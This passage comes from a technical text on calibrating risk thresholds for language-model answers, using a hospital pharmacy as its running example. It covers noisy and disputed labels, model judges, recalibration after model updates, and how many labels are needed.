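- *The judge.* This could be a senior pharmacist, a trainee or another language model.
- *The merging rule.* When several judges disagree, the pharmacy may follow the majority, average the verdicts or count any objection.
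- *The source of failures.* The bad examples may come from a random sample of real answers, from staff complaints, or from someone who constructed them on purpose.

Suppose a nurse asks whether patients may crush a certain tablet. The model's answer is that they must not, because the tablet releases its drug slowly, and it cites a page of the hospital's drug guide. The answer is true, but the cited page covers only the dose. A pharmacist would be right to mark the answer good if the task is to judge whether it is correct, and right to mark it bad if the task is to judge whether the page supports it.

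In the worked example, the system answered 60 of 99 questions, 51 of them correctly. Suppose that 12 of the correct answers cite a page that does not support them, and that 4 of the 9 wrong answers accurately repeat an outdated page. The loss is 9 in 99, or 9.1%, if incorrect answers count as losses, and 17 in 99, or 17.2%, if unsupported answers do. A threshold calibrated under either definition therefore gives no guarantee under the other. Calibrating for support, for example, would not count the 4 outdated answers as losses.

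Labels can also differ when the definition stays the same. Sometimes a pharmacist misreads an answer and would correct the label after a second look, so a statistical correction can try to recover the label pharmacists would agree on. There is no single label to recover when the guidance is ambiguous and competent pharmacists disagree.

### Random labelling errors

Suppose the judges mark a share m of bad answers as good and a share f of good answers as bad, whatever the score. At a given threshold, let F be the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly and G the share that it answers correctly. The pharmacy then measures a loss of

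(1 − m)F + fG,

because the judges overlook mF of the real losses and add fG false ones. The measured loss is at least as high as the real one whenever fG ≥ mF. If that holds at every candidate threshold, the real loss stays within α in expectation, because CRC keeps the measured loss there.

If F = 9% and G = 51%, flipping 5% of all labels at random raises the measured loss to 11.1%. The system gives more correct answers than wrong ones, so random flips mark more correct answers as wrong than wrong answers as correct. This makes the threshold more cautious than it needs to be.

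Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, prove a general result of this kind. They use scores that are higher when a label fits the model's prediction worse. If noisy labels tend to have higher scores than true ones, prediction sets calibrated on the noisy labels still cover the true labels at the promised rate. This usually happens when the noise is *dispersive*, meaning that the noisy labels are more spread out than the true ones. Under further conditions, the result extends to risk control for losses such as the share of true labels missed.

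One of their tests used 10,000 small photographs, each with labels from about 50 people. They calibrated on one person's label for each photograph, which differed from the majority label about 5% of the time. Coverage of the majority labels rose from the intended 90% to about 93%.

Experiments with language models give similar results. *IntroConformal* (2026) studies the factual claims of models that describe images, with a risk budget of 10%. Flipping 15% of the calibration labels cut the true risk from 5.4% to below 0.1% but raised abstention from 25% to 77%. Salem and colleagues' system answered only 8.5% of questions when 10% of labels were flipped. In *SCOPE* (2026), a model compares two answers and abstains if it is unsure. With 20% of the labels flipped, it accepted almost nothing in many settings.

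Simple arithmetic explains some of this collapse. If a share ε of labels flips at random and a share e of the accepted answers is truly wrong, the measured error rate among accepted answers is e + ε(1 − 2e) on average. For ε below one half, this is never less than ε. With a fifth of the labels flipped, even answers that are all correct have an average measured error rate of 20%, twice the budget in *SCOPE*.

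Salem and colleagues call this behaviour valuable where nobody can guarantee the quality of the labels. That claim is too strong, because all three experiments flipped labels at random in both directions. A pharmacist who has just read two hundred good answers is more likely to overlook an error than to see one that isn't there. With m = 30% and f = 2%, the measured loss is 7.3% when the real loss is 9%, so the pharmacy would loosen the threshold. If the judges miss a third of the bad answers and never reject a good one, a measured loss of 10% means a real loss of 15%.

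Einbinder and colleagues tested a similar pattern by relabelling examples of the rarest class as the most common one, and coverage fell below its 90% target. They note that such errors are not uncommon in medicine, where annotators may mark a rare abnormal case as normal. For numerical predictions, coverage also fell when the noise pulled values towards their mean or pushed them all in one direction. They also prove that any noise that changes the distribution of the labels worsens coverage for at least one score. In an earlier version of the work, *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) had judged corrections unnecessary outside "pathological" cases, but they are more guarded in the published version.

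### Correcting for known errors

An operator who knows m and f can solve the formula for the real loss:

F = (measured loss − f × share answered) / (1 − m − f).

In the example with overlooked errors, this gives (7.32% − 0.02 × 60%)/0.68 = 9%, as it should. Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, develop corrections for classification with any number of labels. They show that label noise can raise or lower coverage, and they give an exact expression for the change. They first assume that the error rates are known, then explain how to estimate them when they are not.

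The usual assumption that, given the true label, labelling errors are independent of the input is doubtful for a risk gate. A fluent wrong answer that the model repeats every time gets a low risk score, and it may also be the kind that a pharmacist is most likely to miss. The miss rate would then be highest among the answers that the system lets through, and a correction based on the average miss rate would be too small. *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2026) studies methods that reweight labelled cases using extra information about them.

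A cruder correction needs only an upper bound ε on the share of all cases in which the judges marked a bad answer good. The real loss is then at most ε above the measured loss at every threshold, so the pharmacy can calibrate to α − ε instead of α. Einbinder and colleagues discuss a similar adjustment based on total variation distance, but doubt it is very useful because the distance is hard to estimate without the true labels.

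### When competent judges disagree

Suppose three pharmacists judge each of the 60 answers. All three accept 39 of them, one objects to 12, two object to 3, and all three object to 6. The loss depends on how the pharmacy combines the verdicts.

| An answer's loss is | Total over 99 questions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if all three object | 6 | 6.1% |
| 1 if a majority objects | 9 | 9.1% |
| The share of pharmacists who object | 12 | 12.1% |
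| 1 if anyone objects | 21 | 21.2% |

CRC works with any of these rules, including the fractional one, because it requires only that the loss lie between 0 and 1 and never fall as the threshold rises. If the pharmacy can get only one verdict per answer, it can pick the pharmacist at random each time, which gives the same expected loss as the fractional rule.

Most datasets use the majority rule. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) examined what this rule leaves out, using 1,949 dermatology cases and 419 possible skin conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the plausible conditions for each case. The researchers gave each dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second a half, the third a third and so on, then added up the weights for each condition and scaled the totals to sum to 1. The "voted" label was the condition with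 the most weight.

They calibrated prediction sets to contain the voted label 73% of the time, to match the underlying model's accuracy. On average, the sets contained only 62% of the weight that the dermatologists had spread over the conditions. In one example, the set omitted melanoma, a cancer that some of the dermatologists had considered plausible.

To fix this, they drew ten labels at random for each calibration case, in proportion to the weights, and calibrated on those. This raised the share of the weight covered to 73%, and the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. With more than one draw per case, they can prove only that coverage is at least 1 − 2α, here 46%, although the measured coverage was close to the target. A single draw per case restores the full guarantee but makes the result depend more on chance. A third version uses several draws and comes very close to the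 full guarantee, but requires splitting the calibration data again.

This is consistent with the photograph experiment because the two studies made opposite comparisons. Einbinder and colleagues calibrated on individual labels and tested against the majority label. Their sets were larger than necessary because individual labels vary more than majority labels. Stutz and colleagues calibrated on merged labels and tested against the spread of individual opinion, so their sets were too small. An operator who averages labels before calibrating removes disagreement that will still be present when the system is used.

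Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found the same effect in confidence scores. In a constructed example, annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of inputs. Adjusting the model's confidence to fit the majority labels cut its calibration error on those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error relative to individual annotators' labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. On their real benchmarks, one randomly drawn annotation per example worked as well as the full set of opinions. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, instead predict a set of possible opinion distributions that contains the actual one with a chosen probability.

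All of these methods require choosing a merging rule. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only for the way they turned rankings into weights, and that no method can do better when nobody observes the patient's true condition.

### Five verifiers and one set of citations

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied almost every part of an annotation policy in one study. Four open models answered research questions, either without retrieval or inside one of two literature-review systems, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. Automated verifiers then judged whether each cited passage supported the sentence that cited it.

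The measured share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% under the most lenient of five verifiers to about 18% under the strictest. Some of that range reflects differences between the systems, but changing the verifier alone changed the rate by a factor of three to six on the same outputs. Goo and colleagues had first checked all five verifiers on 208 claim-and-passage pairs from SciFact, a human-labeled dataset.

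| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

Much of the higher rate under strict verifiers therefore comes from false alarms, but the SciFact figures cannot be used to correct the rate. DeBERTa rejected 75% of supported claims on SciFact, yet it flagged only 18% of a sample of 300 citations from the deployed systems. Its false-alarm rate must have been far lower on those citations, and putting the SciFact value into the formula for F would give a negative number of unsupported citations.

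The verifiers also disagreed about which citations to flag. The published rates imply that, of the 300 citations, AttrScore flagged 13 and GPT-4o flagged 20, with only 5 in common. Agreement on flags is twice the overlap divided by the total number of flags, which gives 10/33, or 0.30, for this pair. Across the three pairs of verifiers tested, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.30. Agreement on which citations were supported was 0.90 to 0.96, but high agreement is easy to reach when every verifier marks most citations as supported. Nobody had labelled these 300 citations by hand, so neither the 3% nor the 18% can be taken as the true rate.

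Changing the evidence also had a large effect. Giving the verifier only the beginning of each passage inflated the unsupported rate severalfold. To test the effect of changing the question, Goo and colleagues ran AttrScore on 843 medical items whose labels recorded whether a study's conclusion was yes or no. Agreement was barely above chance (kappa of 0.02). They had expected this, since AttrScore only compares a claim with the passage cited for it and is not built to judge which answer a study should have reached.

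Their conformal guard flags a citation when AttrScore's estimate of support is at or below a cut-off, so a higher cut-off is more cautious here. The guarantee concerns the share of unsupported citations that the guard catches. For calibration, they constructed 1,375 failures from QASA, a dataset of questions about research papers, by pairing claims with other passages from the same paper. A cut-off set to catch 90% of these failures also caught 90% of held-out ones. It caught 37% of 71 claims that SciFact's human annotators marked as unsupported (95% confidence interval 26% to 48%). Even a cut-off set to catch 98% of the constructed failures caught only 61% of the human-labelled ones.

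The constructed failures were easier to detect than the SciFact failures. AttrScore's average support estimate was 0.20 for the constructed failures and 0.50 for the SciFact claims, whose passages were on topic but contradicted the claim. Catching 90% of the SciFact failures required a cut-off that would flag about 46% of the deployed systems' citations, up from about 3% for OpenScholar and 6% for PaperQA2.

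SciFact differs from QASA in its claims and passages as well as in how its failures arose, so the fall from 90% to 37% may reflect both the change of task and the change of annotation policy. Goo and colleagues also consider contradicted claims close to the hardest case, and expect real failures to lie somewhere between the two sets. Isolating the policy's effect would require comparing constructed failures with failures that people found in the same system's output.

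For a new deployment, the paper recommends labelling at least 200 *flagged* citations and recomputing the cut-off from the unsupported ones. If the flags come from the old cut-off, this cannot repair a low catch rate. Every flagged citation scores at or below the old cut-off, so the new one can never be higher, and the unsupported citations that were missed never get labelled. The labels have to come from a random sample of all citations. If 5% of citations are unsupported, finding 200 of them takes about 4,000 labels.

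### Language models as judges

Labels from model judges are cheap, and several of the hallucination experiments described earlier used verdicts from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A threshold calibrated on such labels bounds how often the system gives an answer the judge would reject, which may differ from how often it gives a bad answer.

A vendor can also update a commercial judge without telling the operator. Because the judge only supplies labels, an update after calibration does not change which answers get through, and the guarantee still holds for the old judge's verdicts. But any new labels follow a different policy. Goo and colleagues' results with two AttrScore prompts suggest how large the effect could be. On 802 human-labelled pairs, one prompt accepted 94% of supported claims and caught 48% of unsupported ones, while the other accepted 87% and caught 72%.

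Suppose a system produces 1,000 citations, of which 100 are unsupported. At those rates, the judge would flag 48 bad citations and 52 good ones with the first prompt, and 72 bad and 118 good ones with the second. Switching from the first prompt to the second would raise the measured rate from 10% to 19% although the system had not changed. Switching the other way could hide a real increase in unsupported citations. If the calibration set included labels from both prompts, the threshold would control an error rate that mixed two definitions of "unsupported".

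Pinning the judge's version helps where the provider allows it. Otherwise, the operator can keep a set of answers with human verdicts and run the judge on them before each new batch of labels. Goo and colleagues saved every GPT-4o verdict they used, because the service can return different results for the same input even at a temperature of zero.

Using more judges can improve the labels if some human verdicts are available. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) combined large panels of model judges and used labelled examples to learn how to weight each one. On one benchmark with 174 judges, the full panel had a log loss, a penalty for misplaced confidence, of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate judges. Even a judge that is right only 30% of the time is useful, because reversing its verdicts makes them right 70% of the time. But if an update made that judge right 70% of the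 time, the panel would keep reversing its verdicts until someone collected new labels.

*SCOPE* instead limits how often the judge's accepted verdicts contradict human preferences, and leaves uncertain comparisons undecided. This is useful for ranking models but may be too weak for labelling a calibration set. If up to 10% of the labels could be wrong, the crude correction reduces a 10% risk budget to zero.

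### Human labels as the anchor

Goo and colleagues argue that the guarantee should be based on human labels. They add that a majority vote among verifiers would not be an adequate substitute, because averaging several arbitrary standards does not produce a correct one. If the judge and the generator are wrong about the same thing, such as a drug interaction, the judge will approve the generator's mistakes and the measured loss will stay low.

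One reply is that human policies drift too. Staff leave, guidelines change, and reviewers who rarely see an error begin to skim. A frozen copy of an open model is more consistent than human reviewers. Human labels also lack a single standard. Merging the same dermatologists' opinions in two different ways gave coverage of 73% and 62%.

A frozen judge is consistent, as the reply says, but it can be consistently wrong, and only a comparison with human verdicts would reveal that. The better conclusion is that human policies need version control too. The pharmacy can write down its rules, date them, and include some previously judged answers in each new batch. If the verdicts on those answers change, then the standard has changed.

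When the pharmacy changes its policy deliberately, it can adapt the existing guarantee to the new rules. At any threshold, the loss under the new rules is at most the loss under the old rules plus the share of questions with answers that get through and are good under the old rules but bad under the new ones. Pharmacists can estimate that share by applying both sets of rules to a random sample. For the switch from correctness to support, the share was 12 in 99, which would raise the limit on the expected loss from 10% to about 22%. Relabelling the stored answers and computing a new threshold would bring the limit back to 10%.

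Neither calculation can determine whether the answer about the crushed tablet should count as bad. A nurse who follows it will not harm the patient, but a pharmacist cannot verify it from the page cited. The hospital has to decide which of these matters for its risk budget.

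## Recalibration with fresh labels

An operator who labels a new sample from the changed system can compute a new threshold without estimating the size of the shift. The new cases are exchangeable with the next one, so the original rule and its proof apply again. This makes recalibration the most dependable remedy, though often the most expensive.

### The procedure in order

Suppose the vendor has replaced the pharmacy's model. Recalibration takes five steps.

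1. *Freeze the changed system.* The pharmacy fixes the model version, prompt template, decoding settings, score and labelling rules. It also fixes the risk budget, the candidate thresholds and the number of cases to label, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results.
2. *Sample cases as they will arrive in use.* It draws questions at random from current traffic, over a period long enough to include nights and weekends.
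3. *Score and label the cases.* The frozen system answers each sampled question in the background and scores the answer. A pharmacist judges every answer, including those with high scores, without seeing the score.
4. *Compute the threshold* from these cases alone.
5. *Evaluate the threshold* on further cases that played no part in choosing it.

Bista and colleagues prescribe nearly the same order of steps for updates to an email scorer. Until the new threshold is ready, pharmacists can answer every question themselves, or the old system can keep running if the vendor still offers it.

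The sampling units must be exchangeable. *Episode-Calibrated Action Prefixes from Robot-Object Graph Forecasts* (2026) counts whole robot episodes. Nine episodes of a thousand steps each count as nine cases, because the steps within an episode depend on one another. If nurses ask the pharmacy's system follow-up questions, the unit is the conversation.

The evaluation in step 5 is good for catching serious mistakes, such as a sample that left out the night shift, but it is imprecise. If the true loss is 10%, the loss measured on 200 cases has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, so a result of 7% or 13% is not unusual. If the pharmacy reacts to a bad result by moving the threshold until the evaluation passes, the evaluation cases have become tuning data and the pharmacy needs new ones.

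### One purpose for each label

A score that developers chose or trained on the calibration labels may suit the calibration cases better than it suits the next one.

Suppose the pharmacy has 100 labelled cases and 20 candidate scores. It computes a CRC threshold for each score with a 10% budget, then deploys the score that lets the system answer the most questions. Each threshold on its own has an expected loss of at most 10%, but this selection favours thresholds that are too permissive by chance. If the scores are equally good and the chance errors in their thresholds are independent, the selected score's expected loss is about 16%. Real scores tend to make mistakes on the same cases, which reduces the excess over 10%.

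*Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses "tuning bias" to mean the coverage lost when the same labels are used for both tuning and calibration. The loss grows with the complexity of what is tuned and shrinks as the calibration set grows. *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation* (2026) avoids the problem by choosing the score and settings on one set of labels and reserving another for the final threshold. The lung-cancer triage audit split its patients into three sets for the same reason.

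Adding fresh labels to old ones that influenced the score does not fix the problem. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) works out the worst case for prediction sets. Suppose 50 old cases helped fit the score, 99 cases are fresh, and the coverage target is 90%. The ordinary rule sets the cut-off at the 135th lowest of the 149 scores. If the fitted score gives all 50 old cases very low values, only 85 fresh scores lie at or below that cut-off, and coverage falls to 85%. A safe rule has to use the 140th lowest score. Discarding the old cases and using the 90th lowest of the 99 fresh scores would work at least as well.

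### What can be kept after each change

Some changes leave most of the old calibration data usable.

| What changed | Stored questions | Stored answers | Stored labels | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Keep | Keep | Keep, if nobody tuned the score on them | Rescore the answers |
| Annotation policy | Keep | Keep | Replace | Relabel the answers |
| Generator | Keep | Replace | Replace | Generate, score and label new answers |
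| Task | Replace | Replace | Replace | Collect new questions, then do all of the above |

If several things change at once, the pharmacy has to replace everything that any of the changes makes unusable. The table applies only if stored questions still resemble current traffic.

Rescoring takes little work only if the pharmacy stored the data the new score needs. If the score uses ten sampled replies and the log holds one answer per question, the pharmacy can compute it only if the old model is still available to generate the other nine. If the vendor trained a new generator on the pharmacy's old questions and corrected answers, the generator will do better on those questions than on new ones, so the pharmacy needs new questions too.

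*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives an example of relabelling. An automatic check for an exact match with a reference answer had produced the original labels. The study reviewed 150 responses and applied the revised verdicts wherever the same response occurred, keeping the answers, scores and release decisions fixed. ChatGPT proposed the new verdicts and one person checked them, so this was a test of sensitivity to the labels rather than an independent human standard. The study also kept the old thresholds, whereas a pharmacy that wanted a guarantee under the new policy would then recompute them.

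*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) provides a partial exception to the rule that a new generator needs new answers. Its new generator chooses among samples from an old one, with probabilities that depend on their scores, so labels on the old samples can calibrate the new generator. The finite-sample guarantee covers choices among the samples drawn, and it approaches a guarantee for the ideal generator as the number of samples per prompt grows. A vendor's replacement model is not known to be related to its predecessor in this way.

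### Why unlabelled data are not enough

In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a result similar to those for a new generator, but for prediction sets that must cover each class separately. A small example shows that two shifted distributions can be indistinguishable without labels and still need different thresholds.

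Suppose a hospital sorts patients' messages into "urgent" and "routine", and wants the prediction set to include "urgent" for at least 90% of the urgent messages. Messages about rashes make up 20% of all messages, and urgent messages about other matters make up 5%. The same messages and scores could occur in two different situations. In one, no rash is urgent. In the other, a new drug causes a dangerous reaction and every rash is urgent.

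1. In the second world, rashes account for 20 of every 25 urgent messages, or 80%.
2. Even if the hospital catches every other urgent message, it must include "urgent" for at least 87.5% of the rash messages, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.9.
3. Without labels, any rule produces the same sets in both worlds. A rule that is safe in the second world therefore includes "urgent" for at least 87.5% of rash messages in the first, where none of them needs it.
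4. In the first world, the hospital reviews at least 17.5% of all messages for nothing.

With a million more unlabelled messages, the hospital could estimate more precisely how many concern rashes, but it still could not tell which of the possible worlds it is in. The result also holds for randomized rules. It does not apply if the hospital has good reason to assume covariate shift or label shift, since either assumption rules out some of those worlds. Reweighting therefore remains an option, but the operator has to justify the assumption from something other than the unlabelled data.

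In the experiments, thresholds from old data sometimes transferred well. With a 90% target, a single old threshold for recognising human actions covered 92.4% of cases filmed from new camera angles and 88.1% of cases with new people, but only 50.1% of cases in another dataset recorded with a different sensor. Han and colleagues found nothing in the old thresholds alone that could be used to predict how well they would transfer.

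They also show that bringing a threshold within a tolerance ε of the best valid one takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε², so halving the tolerance quadruples the labels needed. For K classes at once, each class needs a number proportional to (log K)/ε². These rates hold at a fixed confidence level and assume that the scores are not too sparse near the threshold. For example, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that one class's coverage lies between 90% and 95% takes roughly 400 labels, and narrowing that range to between 90% and 92.5% takes about 2,000.

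### How many labels

The earlier condition for an error-free sample, (1 − α)ᵏ ≤ δ, also certifies selective risk if k counts only the answered cases. Searching over several thresholds requires a larger k because the operator must divide δ among them. The table gives k at 95% confidence.

| Risk budget | One threshold fixed in advance | Searching 100 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 73 |
| 5% | 59 | 149 |
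| 1% | 299 | 757 |

Zhou and Wang obtain the same 73 and 149 for a search over 200 thresholds at 90% confidence, because each test again has an allowance of 0.05%. An operator can avoid the correction for searching by choosing a threshold on separate tuning labels and certifying only that one. The answered-and-wrong loss needs no such correction because it is monotone in the threshold.

If the system answers 60% of questions, the pharmacy must label about 48 to get 29 answered cases. It should also plan for some errors, because a system that is wrong in 2% of its answers has only a 56% chance of answering all 29 correctly. With 61 answered cases, the certificate for a 10% budget allows two errors, and the same system passes 88% of the time. The pharmacy has to fix the number of cases beforehand, since labelling until the test passes would void the certificate.

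Without these corrections, thresholds can exceed the budget too often. In Zhou and Wang's simulations with 200 calibration cases and a 5% budget, thresholds tuned without any certificate exceeded the budget in 49–73% of trials. Salem and colleagues searched 100 thresholds with an uncorrected bound at δ = 5%, and one model's measured error rate exceeded the budget in 11% of random splits. The uncorrected search and chance variation in the error rates measured on the test half are more likely causes than the small calibration set they blame, because the exact binomial bound is valid at every sample size.

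CRC can run on fewer labels, but its true risk varies from one calibration draw to the next. The risk follows the Beta distribution described earlier, which *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) states for coverage. For a 10% budget, the true risk has a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points with 100 labels and 0.95 points with 1,000. About 90% of draws give a true risk between 5.5% and 15% with 100 labels, and between 8.5% and 11.6% with 1,000. With more labels, the true risk exceeds the budget by less, but almost as often. In *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) calculate that even with 500 labels, the risk exceeds a 10% budget in 48% of draws.

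A threshold recomputed from too few fresh labels can do worse than the old one. Han and colleagues compared old and new thresholds on 60 types of human action. In the six types with the lowest coverage, the old thresholds covered 79.3% of cases on average, while new thresholds computed from 19 fresh labels per type covered 75.7%. The new thresholds needed about 42 labels per type to cover more cases than the old ones.

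Salem and colleagues measured how additional labels affect automation. They moved Llama-3.1-8B from a hard exam benchmark to easier science questions, with a 10% budget. The old threshold let it answer 28.8% of the new questions. The table gives the share it answered after the threshold was recalibrated on fresh labels alone or on fresh labels pooled with the old data.

| Fresh labels | Fresh labels alone | Pooled with old data |
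|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 32.7% |
| 50 | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 250 | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 41.7% |

No threshold can pass with 25 labels, because passing takes at least 29 even when the sample has no errors. Pooling the new labels with the old ones provides enough, but the pooled cases are no longer exchangeable with the next case. Here the old questions were harder, so including them mostly made the threshold too cautious. If the old questions had been easier than the new ones, pooling would have made the threshold too permissive.

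An operator can reduce human labelling by using a model judge to choose which outputs people check. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) compares ways of making this choice over successive updates. In one setting, the judge was right 99.9% of the time. With 1,000 prompts to choose from, four competing methods needed 1.1 to 2.3 times as many labels as the paper's own design, and with 9,000 prompts they needed 1.4 to 12.6 times as many.

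### A new prompt template

Salem and colleagues also tested recalibration after a change of prompt. Qwen3-4B answered multiple-choice science questions under its default template, a template that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one in formal academic language. The limit was a 10% error rate among answered questions. The reasoning template made a large difference, but the formal template made almost none, with an error rate of 7.8% and 90.0% of questions answered whether or not they recalibrated.

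| | Default template | Reasoning, old threshold | Reasoning, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate among answers | 7.3% | 20.3% | 6.7% |
| Share of questions answered | 86.9% | 67.4% | 36.0% |
| Right answers per 100 questions | 81 | 54 | 34 |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 6 | 14 | 2 |

Recalibration brought the error rate back within the budget but nearly halved the share of questions answered. For every 100 questions, it withheld about 11 wrong answers and 20 right ones. An operator with these figures would probably go back to the default template, which gave more than twice as many right answers within the same budget.

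Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to reasoning prompts, which they say spread the model's probability more widely and so raise its scores, even on correct answers. That explains why the system answered fewer questions under the old threshold, but not why the error rate nearly tripled, since higher scores on all answers would have made the old threshold more cautious. The model must also have made more mistakes, or given more of its mistakes low scores. The experiment used one small model and a benchmark with a ready-made answer key. The pharmacy would need an expert to judge each of the few hundred examples that Salem and colleagues call cheap.

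### Repeated recalibration

A pharmacy whose vendor updates the model every month may have to recalibrate twelve times a year. If each round uses independent labels and a certificate with a 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in the year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, and on average 0.6 of the twelve thresholds would exceed the budget. That may be acceptable to a hospital that cares about total harm over the year, but not to one that has promised to stay within budget every month.

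To keep the chance of any failure in the year at 5%, the pharmacy can give each round a twelfth of that allowance. For a 10% budget, each round then needs at least 53 error-free answered cases instead of 29. If the number of rounds is unknown, round t can use a failure allowance of 0.05/(t(t + 1)), because these allowances never add up to more than 0.05. The first round then needs at least 36 error-free cases, and the twelfth needs at least 77.

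CRC keeps the expected loss within α in every round and has no confidence allowance that repeated rounds could use up. The guarantee fails if the pharmacy repeats a round until it gets a threshold it likes. With 100 labels per round and α = 10%, running three rounds and keeping the most permissive threshold gives an expected loss of about 12.5%.

If the system stays the same while labels accumulate, the operator may want to recompute the threshold after every new label. Hultberg and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, thresholds recomputed indefinitely with an ordinary one-time certificate will exceed the risk budget infinitely often. They derive a larger safety margin that, with probability at least 1 − δ, keeps every threshold in the sequence within budget. For a 10% budget and δ = 5%, their formula gives the first usable threshold at 66 labels, compared with 29 for a one-time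 certificate. At 1,000 labels, it requires a calibration loss of at most 6.5%, while a one-time certificate allows about 8.4%. The proof assumes that all the cases come from one distribution, so the label count must restart from zero when the generator changes.

### When the threshold changes the cases

Fresh labels reflect the conditions under which the operator collected them. If the new threshold changes those conditions, the calibration set is out of date as soon as the threshold takes effect.

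Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, tested a threshold for detecting trouble in a simulated robot arm. The robot plans a short sequence of movements, carries out some of them, then looks again and replans. At each replan, the controller compares the movements proposed for several wordings of the same instruction, and a large disagreement signals trouble. The researchers set the threshold so that at most 10% of replans in successful runs should exceed it. The disagreement score exceeded it at 15.6% of replans on runs with a fixed replanning schedule, and at 33.3% when the controller used the same score to decide how soon to replan. These percentages are not task failure rates.

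The controller caused the increase by replanning more often when disagreement was high. Suppose disagreement is high for 10% of a run, and the robot replans eight times as often during that time. Then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.9), or 47%, of its replans occur when disagreement is high. The increase appeared within every task, so a different mix of tasks could not explain it. The researchers claim the guarantee only for a monitor that runs on a fixed schedule. For the adaptive controller, they suggest either calibrating repeatedly on its own replans until the threshold settles or reweighting the fixed-schedule data, but they tried neither.

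The same problem arises in any controller that acts on its own calibrated threshold. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* that using a calibrated margin to change a cruise-control filter changes the episodes the car meets, so fresh calibration or another bound is needed. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) gives such a bound. If switching controllers can raise an episode's score by at most ρ from the same starting state, adding ρ to the old cut-off keeps it valid for the new controller, but this requires knowing ρ.

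In the pharmacy, the feedback would come from people. Nurses might learn that short questions get instant answers and start leaving out the patient's other drugs. *Performative Risk Control* handles such reactions by loosening the threshold in small steps. The pharmacy starts at the threshold where the system answers nothing. At each step, it collects labels with the current threshold in use and moves to a looser one only if

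measured loss at the new threshold + margin for sampling error + τ × (size of the step) ≤ α.

The last term allows for the reaction to the move, and τ must exceed the rate at which losses can shift as the threshold moves. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the pharmacy considers moving from 0.30 to 0.36, which makes the last term 0.5 × 0.06 = 3%. If the measured loss at 0.36 is 4% and the sampling margin is 2.5%, the total is 9.5%, so a 10% budget allows the move. The procedure divides δ among the steps and stops when the next step would be too small to matter. With high probability, every threshold along the way stays within budget. But the true reaction rate is usually unknown, so the operator has to choose τ from knowledge of the setting.

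### When only reviewed cases have labels

A gate also affects which cases get labels. After the system goes live, pharmacists see the questions it withholds, and staff act on the answers it gives. A calibration set built from the cases pharmacists reviewed therefore contains few of the cases that can cause a loss, as does a set built from flagged citations.

Suppose 1,000 questions arrive. The system withholds answers to 400, all of which pharmacists review, and answers the other 600. The pharmacy checks a random 30 of those answers and finds three wrong, which suggests about 60 wrong answers among the 600 and a loss of 6% over all questions. But if the pharmacy treats its 430 labelled cases as an ordinary calibration set, it finds three losses in 430, or 0.7%. With a loss limit of 10%, it would then loosen the threshold even though the estimated loss is already 6%.

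*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) constructs examples in which auditors check nearly all the cases with proxy scores above one half and almost none below. The plain average over audited cases is then wrong by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, in either direction, and more audits of the same kind do not reduce the error. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves that labels on the documents a search system selected give no guarantee about the relevant documents it missed, so an audit has to sample rejected documents too. Bista and colleagues face the same bias in their calibration emails, since confirmation that an email is legitimate comes from automatic clearance, analysts or customers. They match the calibration sample to the test sample on recorded features, which helps only with differences that those features capture.

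When the sampling rates are known, weighting can correct exactly for how the labels were selected. The pharmacy checked one answered question in 20 and every withheld one, so it can weight the checked answers by 20 and the withheld ones by 1. Selection depended only on the score, so this is a covariate shift with known weights, and the weighted rule from the section on changes of task applies. Weighting reduces the effective sample size from 430 labels to about 81, because 30 of the labels carry most of the weight. A simple random sample of all questions needs no weights, and 100 labels collected that way would be more informative than these 430.

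## Detecting a shift and adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

Recalibration begins when somebody knows that the system has changed. Vendors do not always announce updates, and the questions can drift gradually without notice, so the pharmacy also has to monitor the running system. It can ask three questions, which may have different answers: whether the inputs or scores have changed, whether the loss has risen above the budget, and whether the threshold should move.

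| Event | Inputs or scores changed? | Loss above budget? | Should the threshold move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital adds a ward code, which the software strips out | Yes | No | No |
| New safety advice makes some usual answers wrong | No | Yes | Yes, down |
| A better model makes fewer errors at every threshold | Yes | No | Yes, up |
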